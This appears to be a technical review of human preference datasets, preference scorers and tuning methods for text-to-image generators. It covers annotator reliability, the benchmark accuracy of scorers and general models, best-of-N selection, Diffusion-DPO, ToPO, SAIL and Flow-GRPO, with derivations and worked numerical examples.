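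Ma and colleagues report 76.5 per cent agreement for HPDv3 and 59.9 per cent for HPDv2. The HPDv2 figure is lower than every figure in Wu and colleagues' own breakdown by generator, so the two groups must have calculated agreement differently or on different pairs. Of the newly annotated pairs, Ma and colleagues used only those with a confidence level above 95 per cent to train HPSv3. This removes careless errors, but it probably also removes many close contests in which one image looks better and the other follows the prompt.

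### Which qualities drive the choice

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) had more than 40 AI researchers rate the same pairs on six attributes and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute (aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, style, and composition, meaning whether objects were where the prompt put them) except object adherence. They suggest that object adherence may be relatively unimportant to people's preferences.

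Another possible explanation is that both images usually contained the requested objects, since they came from 14 leading open models. Object adherence would then have had little chance to affect the overall rating. The strong correlation with composition also suggests that people cared about part of the prompt. But one person gave all the ratings for a pair, so someone who liked an image may have rated it generously on everything. The raters' profession seems a smaller problem, because college students gave similar ratings on a subset of the pairs.

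*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) instead finds that when both images are of high quality, annotators consistently favour the one that follows the prompt more closely. The evidence is thin, consisting of a few example pairs and a correlation between a measure of prompt matching and the scores of automatic preference models. Still, the finding is compatible with HPDv2's rule that annotators should choose between similarly appealing images by how well they follow the prompt. If generators keep getting better at making attractive images, prompt adherence may decide more choices.

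Liang and colleagues compared the ratings from their RichHF-18K annotators with scores from PickScore, a model trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users. The correlation was 0.35 for match to the prompt, 0.13 for aesthetics and almost zero for plausibility. This suggests, indirectly, that match to the prompt influenced the users' choices. However, some of the correlation may come from CLIP, the model PickScore was fine-tuned from, rather than from those choices. The comparison also mixes images from different prompts, and scores aren't strictly comparable across prompts.

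None of these studies varied prompt adherence and visual appeal independently when asking people to choose between images. An experiment could do this by having people choose between versions of the same scene, in good or bad lighting and with or without the requested ball. Without such an experiment, it is hard to say how much better an image must look for people to prefer it despite a missing object.

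### What the datasets leave out

Many of the images come from generators that few people would now use. HPDv2's training set consists of photographs and images from CogView2, DALL·E 2, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and about 30 per cent of HPDv3's images come from HPDv2. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10 per cent of Pick-a-Pic's images were free of artefacts and implausible details. In such a dataset, people may choose an image because its hands have fewer extra fingers. A scorer needs other examples to learn to compare two sharp, attractive images that differ only in the number of cubes they show. The open-image-preferences dataset has newer images, from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but *Seeing Through Preferences* reports that it contains only 7,459 pairs.

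Some prompts also appear far more often than others. Wu and colleagues found that the 5 per cent of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 35 per cent of Pick-a-Pic's examples. To compensate, Kirstain and colleagues give each example less weight the more often its prompt appears. Ma and colleagues limit HPDv3 to 50 images per prompt. Because of repetition, a dataset can contain less useful information than its number of pairs suggests. *Seeing Through Preferences* cites a study in which a carefully chosen 5 per cent of the preference data gave better results than all of it.

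The annotators are not representative of the people who use image generators. Nearly 96 per cent of ImageReward's annotators had at least a college-level education, and 89 per cent of HPDv3's were between 18 and 40. Pick-a-Pic recruited its users through social media. Its anonymous user identifiers let researchers study individual tastes, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for the 631 users with the most pairs. The Rapidata votes in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* have no such identifiers, and about half of them record neither the voter's country nor language.

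Language is a more direct problem for judging adherence, because an annotator who doesn't know what a word means can't tell whether the image shows it. The instructions for both ImageReward and HPDv2 mention machine translation of the prompts, and the HPDv2 instructions warn that it can garble names. ImageReward's annotators received Chinese translations and could look up unfamiliar words, or leave some unexplained and judge the image as a whole.

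Even people who understand the whole prompt may not check all of it. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices, with the prompt on screen and no time limit. A choice took 11 seconds on average. People spent 2.3 seconds looking at the image they chose and 2.1 seconds looking at the other, and their eyes paused about ten times on each image. Ten pauses are barely enough to look once at each of the cube prompt's nine parts, and many prompts are much longer. However, people can take in several details at a glance, and the study didn't analyse which parts of the images they looked at.

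HPDv3's annotators may have been even quicker. Ma and colleagues published two examples in which annotators took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds, and the fastest answers took about one second. Papadopoulos and colleagues also asked people how sure they were, and people reported "low confidence" in about one choice in six. A dataset that stores only the winning image gives those choices the same weight as the rest.

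## Do preference models agree with fresh human judgements?

A preference model can match the choices of the people who labelled its training data and still fail to predict preferences for new images or from new people. To test this, researchers collect pairs of images the model never trained on and ask people which image in each pair they prefer. They then count how often the model scores that image higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

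### A test on 1,000 new pairs

The broadest recent test is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs, with prompts from five existing benchmarks and images from eight generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

The researchers first removed easy pairs, which would not separate good scorers from bad ones. Nine vision-language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, judged every pair twice, once in each order. The researchers dropped a pair if at least 90 per cent of its 18 verdicts agreed.

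Three professional annotators, who didn't know which generator had made which image, then judged each remaining pair. They rated both images from 0 to 3 for faithfulness to the prompt and for quality, rated any lettering, and gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely, were undecided or tied, leaving only about half of the annotated pairs.

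On the remaining pairs, the annotators agreed with each other 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for ImageReward's annotators. Much of the difference comes from discarding the contested pairs, so the higher figure isn't evidence that people usually agree about images. However, human disagreement can't explain a scorer's low accuracy on this test.

Each general model judged every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately. A model that always chose the first image would therefore score 50 per cent.

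### Preference models against general models

| Scorer | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity of embeddings | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | Probability that a general model answers "yes" | 58.3% |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | Preference model | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% |
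| Qwen3-VL-32B | General model, asked to compare | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | General model, asked to compare | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model, asked to compare | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone can move each figure by about three points either way. The CLIP score is therefore no better than chance here, and the four scorers from VQAScore to HPSv3 are too close to rank reliably.

Hu and colleagues conclude that preference training improves a given base model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, scored 50.4 per cent when comparing two images. UnifiedReward, which starts from that model, scored 59.8 per cent. PickScore similarly beat the CLIP score by 7.6 points.

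VQAScore used the same Qwen model with no preference training but still reached 58.3 per cent, using the model's probability of "yes" for each image as the score. Most of UnifiedReward's gain could therefore come from getting a usable score out of the model, and only a little from training on human choices.

Larger general models did better still, even though they weren't trained to score images. They had an advantage because Hu and colleagues gave them instructions that closely followed the annotators' rubric. Most preference models can't take such instructions, so they apply whatever criteria their training data contained. For ImageReward and HPSv2, those criteria usually favour looks over following the prompt. Larger models also didn't always score higher. GPT-4o scored 60.3 per cent, level with HPSv3, and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored slightly below the 32-billion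 one.

Newer models had not raised the top score by August 2026, when *RubricRM* (2026) reported 74.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same as its predecessor, and 67.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Asking the same model repeatedly helps little. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over nine answers and gained at most 1.2 points, averaged over the benchmark's four tasks, which suggests that the models make the same mistakes each time. Narrower questions are easier. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), two vision-language models answered yes/no questions about single details with 92 to 93 per cent accuracy.

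The filtering removed easy pairs, so every scorer looks worse than it would in ordinary use, and HPSv3 doesn't necessarily get two in five everyday comparisons wrong. But the filter ran before people saw the images, so it also removed any pair on which all nine models made the same mistake. That probably makes general models look better than they otherwise would.

The accuracies also measure agreement with overall preference. The annotators rated faithfulness separately, but Hu and colleagues didn't use those ratings to score the models, so the figures don't isolate prompt adherence.

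### Two images from one generator

More than half of the benchmark's pairs contain two images from the same generator, and these pairs are harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 70.4 per cent of them, compared with 79.7 per cent when the images came from different generators. The figures were 66.8 and 75.6 per cent for GPT-5, and 59.1 and 71.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B.

When one generator is better than the other, a judge can often choose correctly from general image quality. Two images from one generator usually share a style and a level of polish, so the choice depends on details. In one of the benchmark's pairs, both images came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and people rejected one because it showed only five people, which didn't match the prompt.

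The lower figure matters more for improving a generator, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both compare several images that one generator made for one prompt. Hu and colleagues report this split only for the five most accurate judges, all of them general models. If HPSv3 had the same gap as Gemini 3 Pro, it would be right on about 56 per cent of same-generator pairs.

### Do scorers age?

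Hu and colleagues suggest that preference models do poorly on the new pairs partly because they were trained on images from older generators. The ranking of the scorers only weakly supports this. HPSv3, from 2025, beat ImageReward and HPSv2, both from 2023. But PickScore, also from 2023, came within two points of HPSv3 even though it was trained mostly on images full of artefacts.

HPSv3's lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much larger on older images than on newer ones. On ImageReward's test pairs, which come from early generators, Su and colleagues found that HPSv3 was right 66.8 per cent of the time and Qwen, scored by its probability of "yes", 56.6 per cent. Preference training was thus worth about ten points on these images. On Hu and colleagues' newer images, HPSv3 led VQAScore with the same Qwen model by 1.9 points. The age of the images may explain the difference, but so may the filtering,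 the wording of the question to Qwen, and the instructions to ImageReward's annotators.

*HPSv3++*, released in June 2026, tested ageing in preference models by retraining its scorer on HPDv3++, the dataset of Qwen-Image pictures with separate labels for text following and aesthetics. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset.

| Scorer | Text following | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
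| Original HPSv3 | 73.3% | 74.5% |
| HPSv3 moved to a newer base model, Qwen3-VL | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| The same, after training on HPDv3++ | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| Final HPSv3++ | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Training on the new labels raised both accuracies above those in the second row, as expected if HPSv3 had been out of date. But compared with the original HPSv3, accuracy on text following improved by 6.5 points, while accuracy on aesthetics barely improved. If old images had been the main problem, both should have improved. The new labels also include separate judgements of which image follows the text better, which HPSv3's annotators were never asked to make. This may have mattered more than the newer images.

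The last step used unlabelled images from generators of different quality and at different stages of tuning. It trained the scorer to spread its scores more widely within a group of images and to adjust for how capable the generator was. Accuracy on text following rose by another 8.3 points, which is hard to explain because the only human labels in this step were about aesthetics.

The 88.1 per cent also isn't comparable with the 60.2 per cent that HPSv3 scored on Hu and colleagues' pairs. For HPDv3++, annotators picked the best and worst of six images, which are relatively easy to tell apart. The dataset's automatic filter probably removed some of the hardest cases too. On MJ-Bench, an outside benchmark with a section on matching the prompt, HPSv3++ scored 69.8 per cent, only 0.8 points more than HPSv3. HPSv3++ clearly learned to predict these annotators' judgements of Qwen-Image pictures,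 but there is much weaker evidence that it judges prompt adherence better in general.

Scorers may also age because they penalise detail. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP mark an image down for showing more than the prompt mentions. They approximate the CLIP score as

score ≈ S / √(T × V)

where T is the amount of information in the prompt, V the amount in the image, and S the amount they share. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units and a plain image contains 9, of which 3 are shared. The score is 3 / √36, or 0.5. A richer image with 16 units and the same 3 in common scores 3 / √64, or 0.375, although it shows just as much of what the user asked for. As generators add more texture, lighting and background, V grows and the score falls.

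Ba and colleagues took 800 prompts, had a language model write a more detailed version of each, and gave both versions to six generators. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore gave lower average scores to images from the detailed prompts for all six generators. The drops were often small. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, PickScore's average fell from 21.95 to 21.85. A scorer that measures only aesthetics gave the images from the detailed prompts higher scores every time.

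Nobody asked people to choose between these images, so the test shows that the scorers give lower scores to images with added detail, but not that those scores are wrong. The teacher who wants plain cubes for her counting exercise would also prefer the images without it.

Ba and colleagues got a contrasting result in a second test, in which they took pairs from Pick-a-Pic, added a detailed image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to each, and assumed that the new image was the best of the three. PickScore ranked the new image above the user's choice in 75 per cent of cases, and HPSv2 in 72 per cent. The penalty for detail seems too small to outweigh a large difference in quality between generators, though it could still affect the choice between two images from the same generator.

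Ba and colleagues' scorer, ICT, ranked the detailed image first every time, but they had trained it on the assumption that the detailed image should be preferred. On the pairs where a person had chosen an image, ICT matched that choice 65 per cent of the time and PickScore 75 per cent.

### Picking the best of several images

Best-of-N selection uses a scorer to pick one of several generated images without changing the generator. Hu and colleagues made eight images per prompt and had a general-purpose model choose between them in a knockout tournament. When GPT-5 chose, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a set of prompts that test composition, rose from 73 to 79 per cent.

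This experiment tested seven general models. Those that were more accurate on the 1,000 pairs also tended to select better images, with a correlation above 0.8. But an automatic metric, not people, scored the selected images. GenAI-Bench's metric, VQAScore, matched human judgements on only 58.3 per cent of Hu and colleagues' pairs.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, checked Qwen3-VL-8B's selections against human ratings. They asked the model to find the best image in sets of nine for one prompt, each rated by three people. In the table, 0 per cent means no better than a random pick, and 100 per cent means always finding the image with the highest human rating.

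| How the model chose | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All nine images in one message | 27.6% |
| Knockout tournament | 29.8% |
| A separate rating for each image | 31.0% |
| Every pair in both orders, with the answers combined | 38.0% |

The last method, Swap-Pair, shows the model each pair of images in both orders and adds up its confidence in each image, which cancels any preference for the image shown first. Eight images need 56 comparisons, against seven for a knockout. Even with the extra comparisons, Swap-Pair missed more than three fifths of the improvement available from choosing among images the generator had already made.

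The method matters because a general model's choice can easily change with the order of the images or with which other images it sees. When Chang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B eight images in one message and then shuffled them, its first choice changed in 62.5 per cent of groups. In another case, Qwen3-VL-32B correctly picked the image that people had ranked first of three. When the researchers added a fourth image, which was made for a different prompt and was plainly worse, the model switched to one of the other two original images. A preference model that scores each image separately can't make this mistake, because adding an image doesn't change the scores of the others.

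Scorers that predict human choices about equally well can also differ in how well they select images that follow the prompt. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with their own scorer, which had also been trained on examples that pair one image with two descriptions. On ImageReward's test pairs, the two reached 66.8 and 66.3 per cent accuracy. They then used each scorer to pick the best of 50 images for prompts from GenEval, an automatic test of objects, counts, colours and positions. With FLUX.1-Schnell as the generator, their scorer's picks passed 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with at most 75.7 per cent for any rival scorer's picks. Preference training had lowered HPSv3's results on tests of visual understanding by 12.9 points, a loss that doesn't show in its accuracy on overall preferences.

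Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a sharper mismatch in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. They retrained a small scorer on a generator's own outputs, using automatic checks to label which ones were right. The share of generated images that passed the checks rose by 5.4 points, but the scorer's accuracy fell on every preference benchmark they used. When scorers selected answers in captioning and question-answering tasks, benchmark rank didn't predict which scorer would select best. This conflicts with the strong correlation found by Hu and colleagues, possibly because they compared general models of very different ability, where the stronger model is likely to be better at both tasks.

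Training a generator against a scorer is a harder test of the scorer than using it to select images. In best-of-N selection, a scorer can do only limited damage because it chooses among images that the unchanged generator would have made. Tuning can move the generator towards images that the scorer overrates and that no benchmark pair contains. Two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can make different mistakes, so accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a generator could learn to exploit.

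## Training experiments: what tuning on preferences gains

Tuning a generator takes a lot of compute, but the tuned generator needs no more compute per image than the original. Best-of-N selection from the original generator is a useful baseline. If picking the best of eight images works just as well, the main benefit of tuning is not having to generate the other seven.

### Training on images weighted by score

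Lee and colleagues used their yes/no labels in one of the first tuning experiments. They trained a scorer to predict the labels, scored images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and then trained the generator on those images with this loss:

loss = average of −r(x, c) log p(x | c) over generated images + β × average of −log p(x | c) over ordinary training images

Here r(x, c) is the score and p(x | c) is the generator's probability of producing image x for prompt c. In practice, the usual denoising loss replaces −log p. An image with a score of 0.9 has nine times the influence of one with a score of 0.1. This part of the loss gives low-scoring images little weight but does not push the generator away from them. The second part uses 625,000 pictures from the web to keep the results looking natural.

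For each of 120 prompts, nine raters compared four images from the tuned model with four from the original, and judged prompt match and image quality separately. On prompt match, the tuned model won at least seven of the nine votes for 50 per cent of the prompts. On quality, the original was slightly ahead, by 15 per cent to 10.

Lee and colleagues measured image quality with FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. Training only on the labelled images raised FID from 13.97 to 26.59. When they added unlabelled generated images and the web pictures, FID rose only to 16.76, and the average score for prompt match did not fall. Even then, the tuned model sometimes oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or produced very similar images for the same prompt.

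Selecting images from the original model did nearly as well as tuning it. When the same scorer picked the best four of 16 images, these won at least seven votes on prompt match for 46 per cent of the prompts, with no loss of quality. In a direct comparison, the tuned model beat selection on prompt match by 20 per cent to 10 per cent but lost on quality by 3 per cent to 20 per cent.

### Gradients and policy gradients

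Later methods in 2023 used the score more directly. A scorer such as ImageReward is a neural network, so its gradient can be computed to show how each pixel should change to raise the score. ReFL, which the ImageReward paper introduced, and DRaFT pass this gradient from the finished picture back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Going back through every step takes a lot of memory, so ReFL and some versions of DRaFT use only late steps.

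This is a drawback for prompt adherence. Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* that the early steps decide an image's overall structure, and that the gradient fades before it reaches them even when it passes through the whole chain. By the late steps, the number of cubes and their position relative to the ball are largely fixed. Late steps can still improve texture and lighting, which many scorers also reward.

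DDPO and DPOK treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the generator has a noisy latent and a prompt, and its decision is which slightly cleaner latent to move to. The only reward is the finished image's score. If each move includes some randomness, the generator assigns it a probability, and a policy gradient raises the probability of the moves that led to a high score:

change in weights ∝ score × sum over steps of the gradient of log p(next latent | current latent, prompt)

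Reinforcement learning needs only the score's value, not its gradient, so the reward can come from a program that counts objects or reads lettering. DPOK also adds a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the original. The training signal is noisy because a single score for the finished image doesn't show which denoising steps helped, so the generator has to make many images during training.

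### Deriving direct preference optimisation for diffusion

Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, the version of direct preference optimisation for diffusion models, in 2023. It needs no new images during training.

The derivation starts from the formula for an image's score that follows from the penalised objective. Let w be the chosen image and l the rejected one, p the tuned generator's probability and p₀ the frozen original's. Putting the formula into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

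loss = −log σ(β [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

A language model can compute the probability of its output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisy latents, so computing the image's probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all those sequences. Diffusion-DPO avoids this by using denoising errors instead. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument.

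Take the latent x of an image and mix it with noise ε:

x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) ε

The value of α is near 1 when there is little noise and near 0 when there is a lot. The network predicts the noise as ε̂, and rearranging the equation turns this into an estimate of the clean latent:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α) ε̂) / √α

The estimate misses the true latent by √((1 − α)/α) times the error in the predicted noise. Now treat x̂ as the centre of a bell curve. The log probability of the true latent is then a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, ‖ε − ε̂‖². Call this squared error E for the tuned network and E₀ for the frozen one. The constants are the same for both networks, so

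log(p(x) / p₀(x)) ≈ −k (E(x) − E₀(x))

for some positive k. Substituting this for both images and absorbing k into β gives the Diffusion-DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(−β [(E(w) − E₀(w)) − (E(l) − E₀(l))])

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for flow models, where E is the error in the predicted direction from picture to noise.

### What one update does

A training step with this loss works as follows:

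1. Take a preference pair and add noise to both images.
2. Have the tuned and frozen networks predict the noise in each, which gives four errors.
3. Adjust the tuned network to lower its error on the chosen image and raise its error on the rejected one, relative to the frozen network.

Lowering the error on an image makes the generator more likely to produce images like it. Suppose the frozen network's error is 0.1000 on both images, and the tuned network's error is 0.0998 on the chosen image, w, and 0.1001 on the rejected one. With β at 2,000, the input to the sigmoid is 0.6, so the tuned generator implies a 65 per cent chance that a person would choose w. At the start of training the two networks are identical, so the chance is 50 per cent. As with a preference model, training changes the network less on pairs that it already ranks confidently in the right order.

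The loss depends only on the difference between the change in denoising error on the chosen image and the change on the rejected one. It can fall even if the tuned network gets worse at denoising the chosen image, as long as it gets worse still on the rejected one. The loss also treats all parts of the image alike, so if an image was chosen because it included the blue ball, the update still applies to the table, the lighting and the background.

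### What Diffusion-DPO gains

*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with its released Diffusion-DPO version on preference scores and tests of prompt adherence. The comparison also includes ToPO, the paper's own refinement of Diffusion-DPO.

| Measure | SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | ToPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.87 | 22.26 | 22.27 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
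| GenEval, average of six skills | 57.8% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| GenEval, two objects | 79.6% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| GenEval, counting | 41.9% | 45.0% | 49.2% |
| GenEval, colours on the right objects | 26.5% | 29.8% | 29.4% |
| GenEval, position | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16.8% |

Diffusion-DPO clearly raised the preference scores but improved adherence only slightly. Its GenEval average rose by 1.4 points, and its position score fell from 51 correct images in 400 to 43, a drop small enough to be chance. On T2I-CompBench, another automatic test of composition, the colour score rose from 0.63 to 0.72, while the spatial score barely changed. This pattern is plausible for a method trained on overall choices between two images. Wrong colours and missing objects are easy to notice, and correct spatial relations are rare in images from the generators that supplied the training pairs.

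Learning from the difference between winning and losing images seems to matter. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the winning images from the same dataset lowered SDXL's PickScore to 21.48 and its GenEval average to 54.6 per cent. Many of those images came from weaker generators, so training on them probably made SDXL worse. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and weaker model, improved with the same fine-tuning.

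Yuan and colleagues found a similar split between preference and adherence in image inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture according to a prompt. They used nine scorers to pick the best and worst candidates, then tuned the inpainting model BrushNet on the resulting pairs. On one benchmark, GPT-4's rating rose from 79.4 to as much as 82.7. VQAScore, which measures prompt match, was 9.06 before tuning and between 9.04 and 9.07 afterward, whichever scorer picked the pairs. On a second benchmark, random pairs raised VQAScore more than any scorer's pairs did. Filling in part of a picture is an easier test of composition than making a whole one, so these results are only indirect evidence about text-to-image systems.

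### Giving credit to the right part of the image

ToPO is meant to focus each update on the part of the image that explains the rater's choice. Suppose a prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and a rater prefers one image because the number is legible. Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit over the whole image and all noise levels, while ToPO gives more weight to the chest and to the noise levels at which the digits take shape.

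ToPO finds these weights without extra labels. The frozen network denoises both images with the same added noise, and ToPO records where and at which noise levels the network's errors on the two images differ most. These differences include background details that aren't in the prompt, so ToPO also uses the network's cross-attention maps, which link each word to regions of the image. A region gets more weight if the two images differ there and a word in the prompt refers to it. The human choice still decides which image to favour.

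Xu and colleagues also asked 16 people to compare images made by SDXL before and after tuning, without telling them which method made each image. The table shows how often they chose ToPO, with ties allowed.

| Question | Against SDXL | Against Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| Visual appeal | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Faithfulness to the prompt | 67.3% | 65.3% |

People preferred ToPO's images on all three questions, most clearly for their looks. ToPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO was almost as large as its lead over the untuned model, so these raters may have seen little difference between Diffusion-DPO's images and the untuned model's. But the panel was small, and the study didn't report a direct comparison between those two models.

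Tests of the weights give mixed support for the explanation. In 300 test cases, words for a requested colour, shape or texture got 26 to 40 per cent more weight than comparable words. Words for counts and spatial relations got slightly less weight than comparable words, though the difference could be due to chance. Counts and spatial relations are the hardest details for generators, and neither has a single region for attention to pick out.

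On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO reached a GenEval average of 50.9 per cent. It reached 47.1 per cent with equal weights and 49.3 per cent with the weights shuffled into random places, so more than half of the gain from unequal weights remained after shuffling. Each version was run only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

The comparison with Diffusion-DPO on that older model is also odd. Both methods started from a version that scored 0.64 on ImageReward, but Diffusion-DPO fell to 0.25 while ToPO with equal weights rose to 0.77. The two methods are similar, so such a large gap suggests a problem with the baseline. The SDXL results, where tuning started from the ordinary model, are a better guide to what ToPO adds.

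### Using fewer human choices

SAIL, by He and colleagues, reduces the number of human choices that direct preference optimisation needs. They first tuned a generator with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, about 6 per cent of the usual number. Reversing the derivation of direct preference optimisation gives an implied score for any image, which is higher the more tuning has reduced the generator's denoising error on that image. They had the generator make eight images for each new prompt, used this score to pick the best and worst, and tuned the generator again on these pairs mixed with human ones.

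After two such rounds, SDXL's ImageReward score rose from 0.69 to 0.98, compared with 0.93 for Diffusion-DPO trained on all the human pairs. Its PickScore reached 22.51, slightly below Diffusion-DPO's 22.59. SAIL therefore performs roughly as well as Diffusion-DPO trained on the full dataset. When He and colleagues left the human pairs out of the later rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, scores fell and images from different random seeds became alike.

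These results are weak evidence about adherence. He et al. describe HPSv2 as their measure of prompt alignment, but the people whose choices trained HPSv2 were told to prioritise looks. The self-made pairs also add no new human judgement. If the first 50,000 choices trained the generator to favour good lighting over including the third cube, later rounds would reinforce that preference.

### How Flow-GRPO works

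Direct preference optimisation learns from a fixed set of images, most of them made by other generators. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead has a flow model make new images throughout training and learn from their scores. It adapts group-relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that had worked well for language models.

A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise, the prompt and the network fix every later step. Policy gradients need random steps because training has to sample different moves to find which ones work, and each move needs a probability that training can raise or lower.

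Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at each step and adjust the step to compensate. Let t be the noise level, v the predicted direction from picture to noise, and Δt a small negative step towards the picture:

next latent = x + [v + (s² / 2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] Δt + s √|Δt| ε

The value of s sets how much fresh noise ε the sampler adds, and s = 0 gives the ordinary sampler. The expression x + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the pure noise in the current blend. Each step removes slightly more of that noise than usual to compensate for the fresh noise. In theory, this keeps the distribution of latents the same at every noise level, so the sampler tries different paths without changing the kind of pictures the generator makes.

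The system next makes a group of images for one prompt, 24 in the released models, and scores them. Each image's advantage is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four images of the cube prompt score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the advantages. If all the images score the same, every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal from the reward.

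The update raises the probability of every step that led to an above-average image and lowers it for every step that led to a below-average one. Each random step follows a bell curve of fixed width, so the update makes a step more likely by moving the centre of the curve towards the latent that the sampler reached. A limit on how far probabilities can change in one update keeps training stable, and the objective again includes a KL penalty. To save time, Liu and colleagues generated training images in 10 steps, then went back to 40 for the final tests.

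### Large gains from rule-based checks

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 per cent, and its accuracy on lettering from 59 to 92 per cent. These gains in adherence are far larger than Diffusion-DPO's, but they came from training on rule-based scores, not human preferences.

For GenEval, an object detector found the objects in each image, and a program compared them with the prompt. The counting score was 1 minus the error as a share of the requested number, so two cubes instead of three scored 0.67. For prompts about colour or position, images received part of the score for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colour or arrangement. For lettering, the system counted the characters it would have to add, remove or change to correct the text, divided that count by the length of the requested text, and subtracted the result from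 1. If the prompt asked for "OPEN LATE", which has nine characters including the space, "OPEN LAATE" would score 0.89 because it has one extra character.

In separate runs, Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a learned preference model, as the reward. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31. This shows that the generator learned to produce images that score higher on PickScore, whose training data mixes prompt adherence with visual appeal. It isn't evidence that preference models can produce gains like those on GenEval. Without a KL penalty, the images from the PickScore run also became much less varied, though automatic measures of image quality held up.

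### Has the generator learned anything new?

A rise from 63 to 95 per cent could mean that the generator learned to make pictures it couldn't make before, or that it now makes its best pictures more reliably. Zhang and Liu (2026) tested which it was in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* by making 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which had appeared in training, before and after Flow-GRPO. Their scoring rule was stricter than the official one because it required exactly the requested number of objects. Under this rule, the average score rose from 51 per cent before tuning to 91 per cent after.

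| Skill | One image, before | One image, after | At least one of 32, before | Untuned images needed to match one tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 89% | 96% | 5 |
| Colours on the right objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 94% | 69% | More than 128 |

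For counting, the original generator nearly always produced at least one correct image in 32 attempts. Training made correct images common, but a user with a perfect checker could have got the same result by making eight images with the original generator and keeping the best. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening, and it is still valuable because few users want to make and check eight images each time.

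On position prompts, by contrast, training gave the generator an ability that selection could not supply. On 31 of the 100 prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella", the original generator failed in all 32 attempts. After training, it solved those prompts 93 per cent of the time. The original could draw the objects, but when both appeared it arranged them as asked in only 5 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent after training.

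Zhang and Liu attribute this to all prompts sharing the same network. The generator can learn about position from a group of 24 images only if some of them show it correctly. When one image in a hundred succeeds, 79 per cent of groups contain no success. But success on other prompts can correct a general tendency to ignore words such as "left of", and the correction carries over to prompts whose groups had none. Position prompts also made up 41 per cent of the training examples, so the generator had many chances to learn from them.

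Further runs by Zhang and Liu, which kept 20 kinds of object out of training, support this account. Early training brought only sharpening. For position prompts, somewhere between 44,000 and 78,000 images into training, the generator began to produce arrangements it had never managed before, first with objects used in training and later, more slowly, with those kept out.

Overall, using the training checker to choose the best of eight untuned images recovered 73 per cent of Flow-GRPO's gain. It recovered only 41 per cent on position but 90 per cent on the other five skills. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' much earlier result, in which selection did nearly as well as tuning for colours, counts and backgrounds. The case for tuning is strongest when the untuned generator almost never gets something right by chance.

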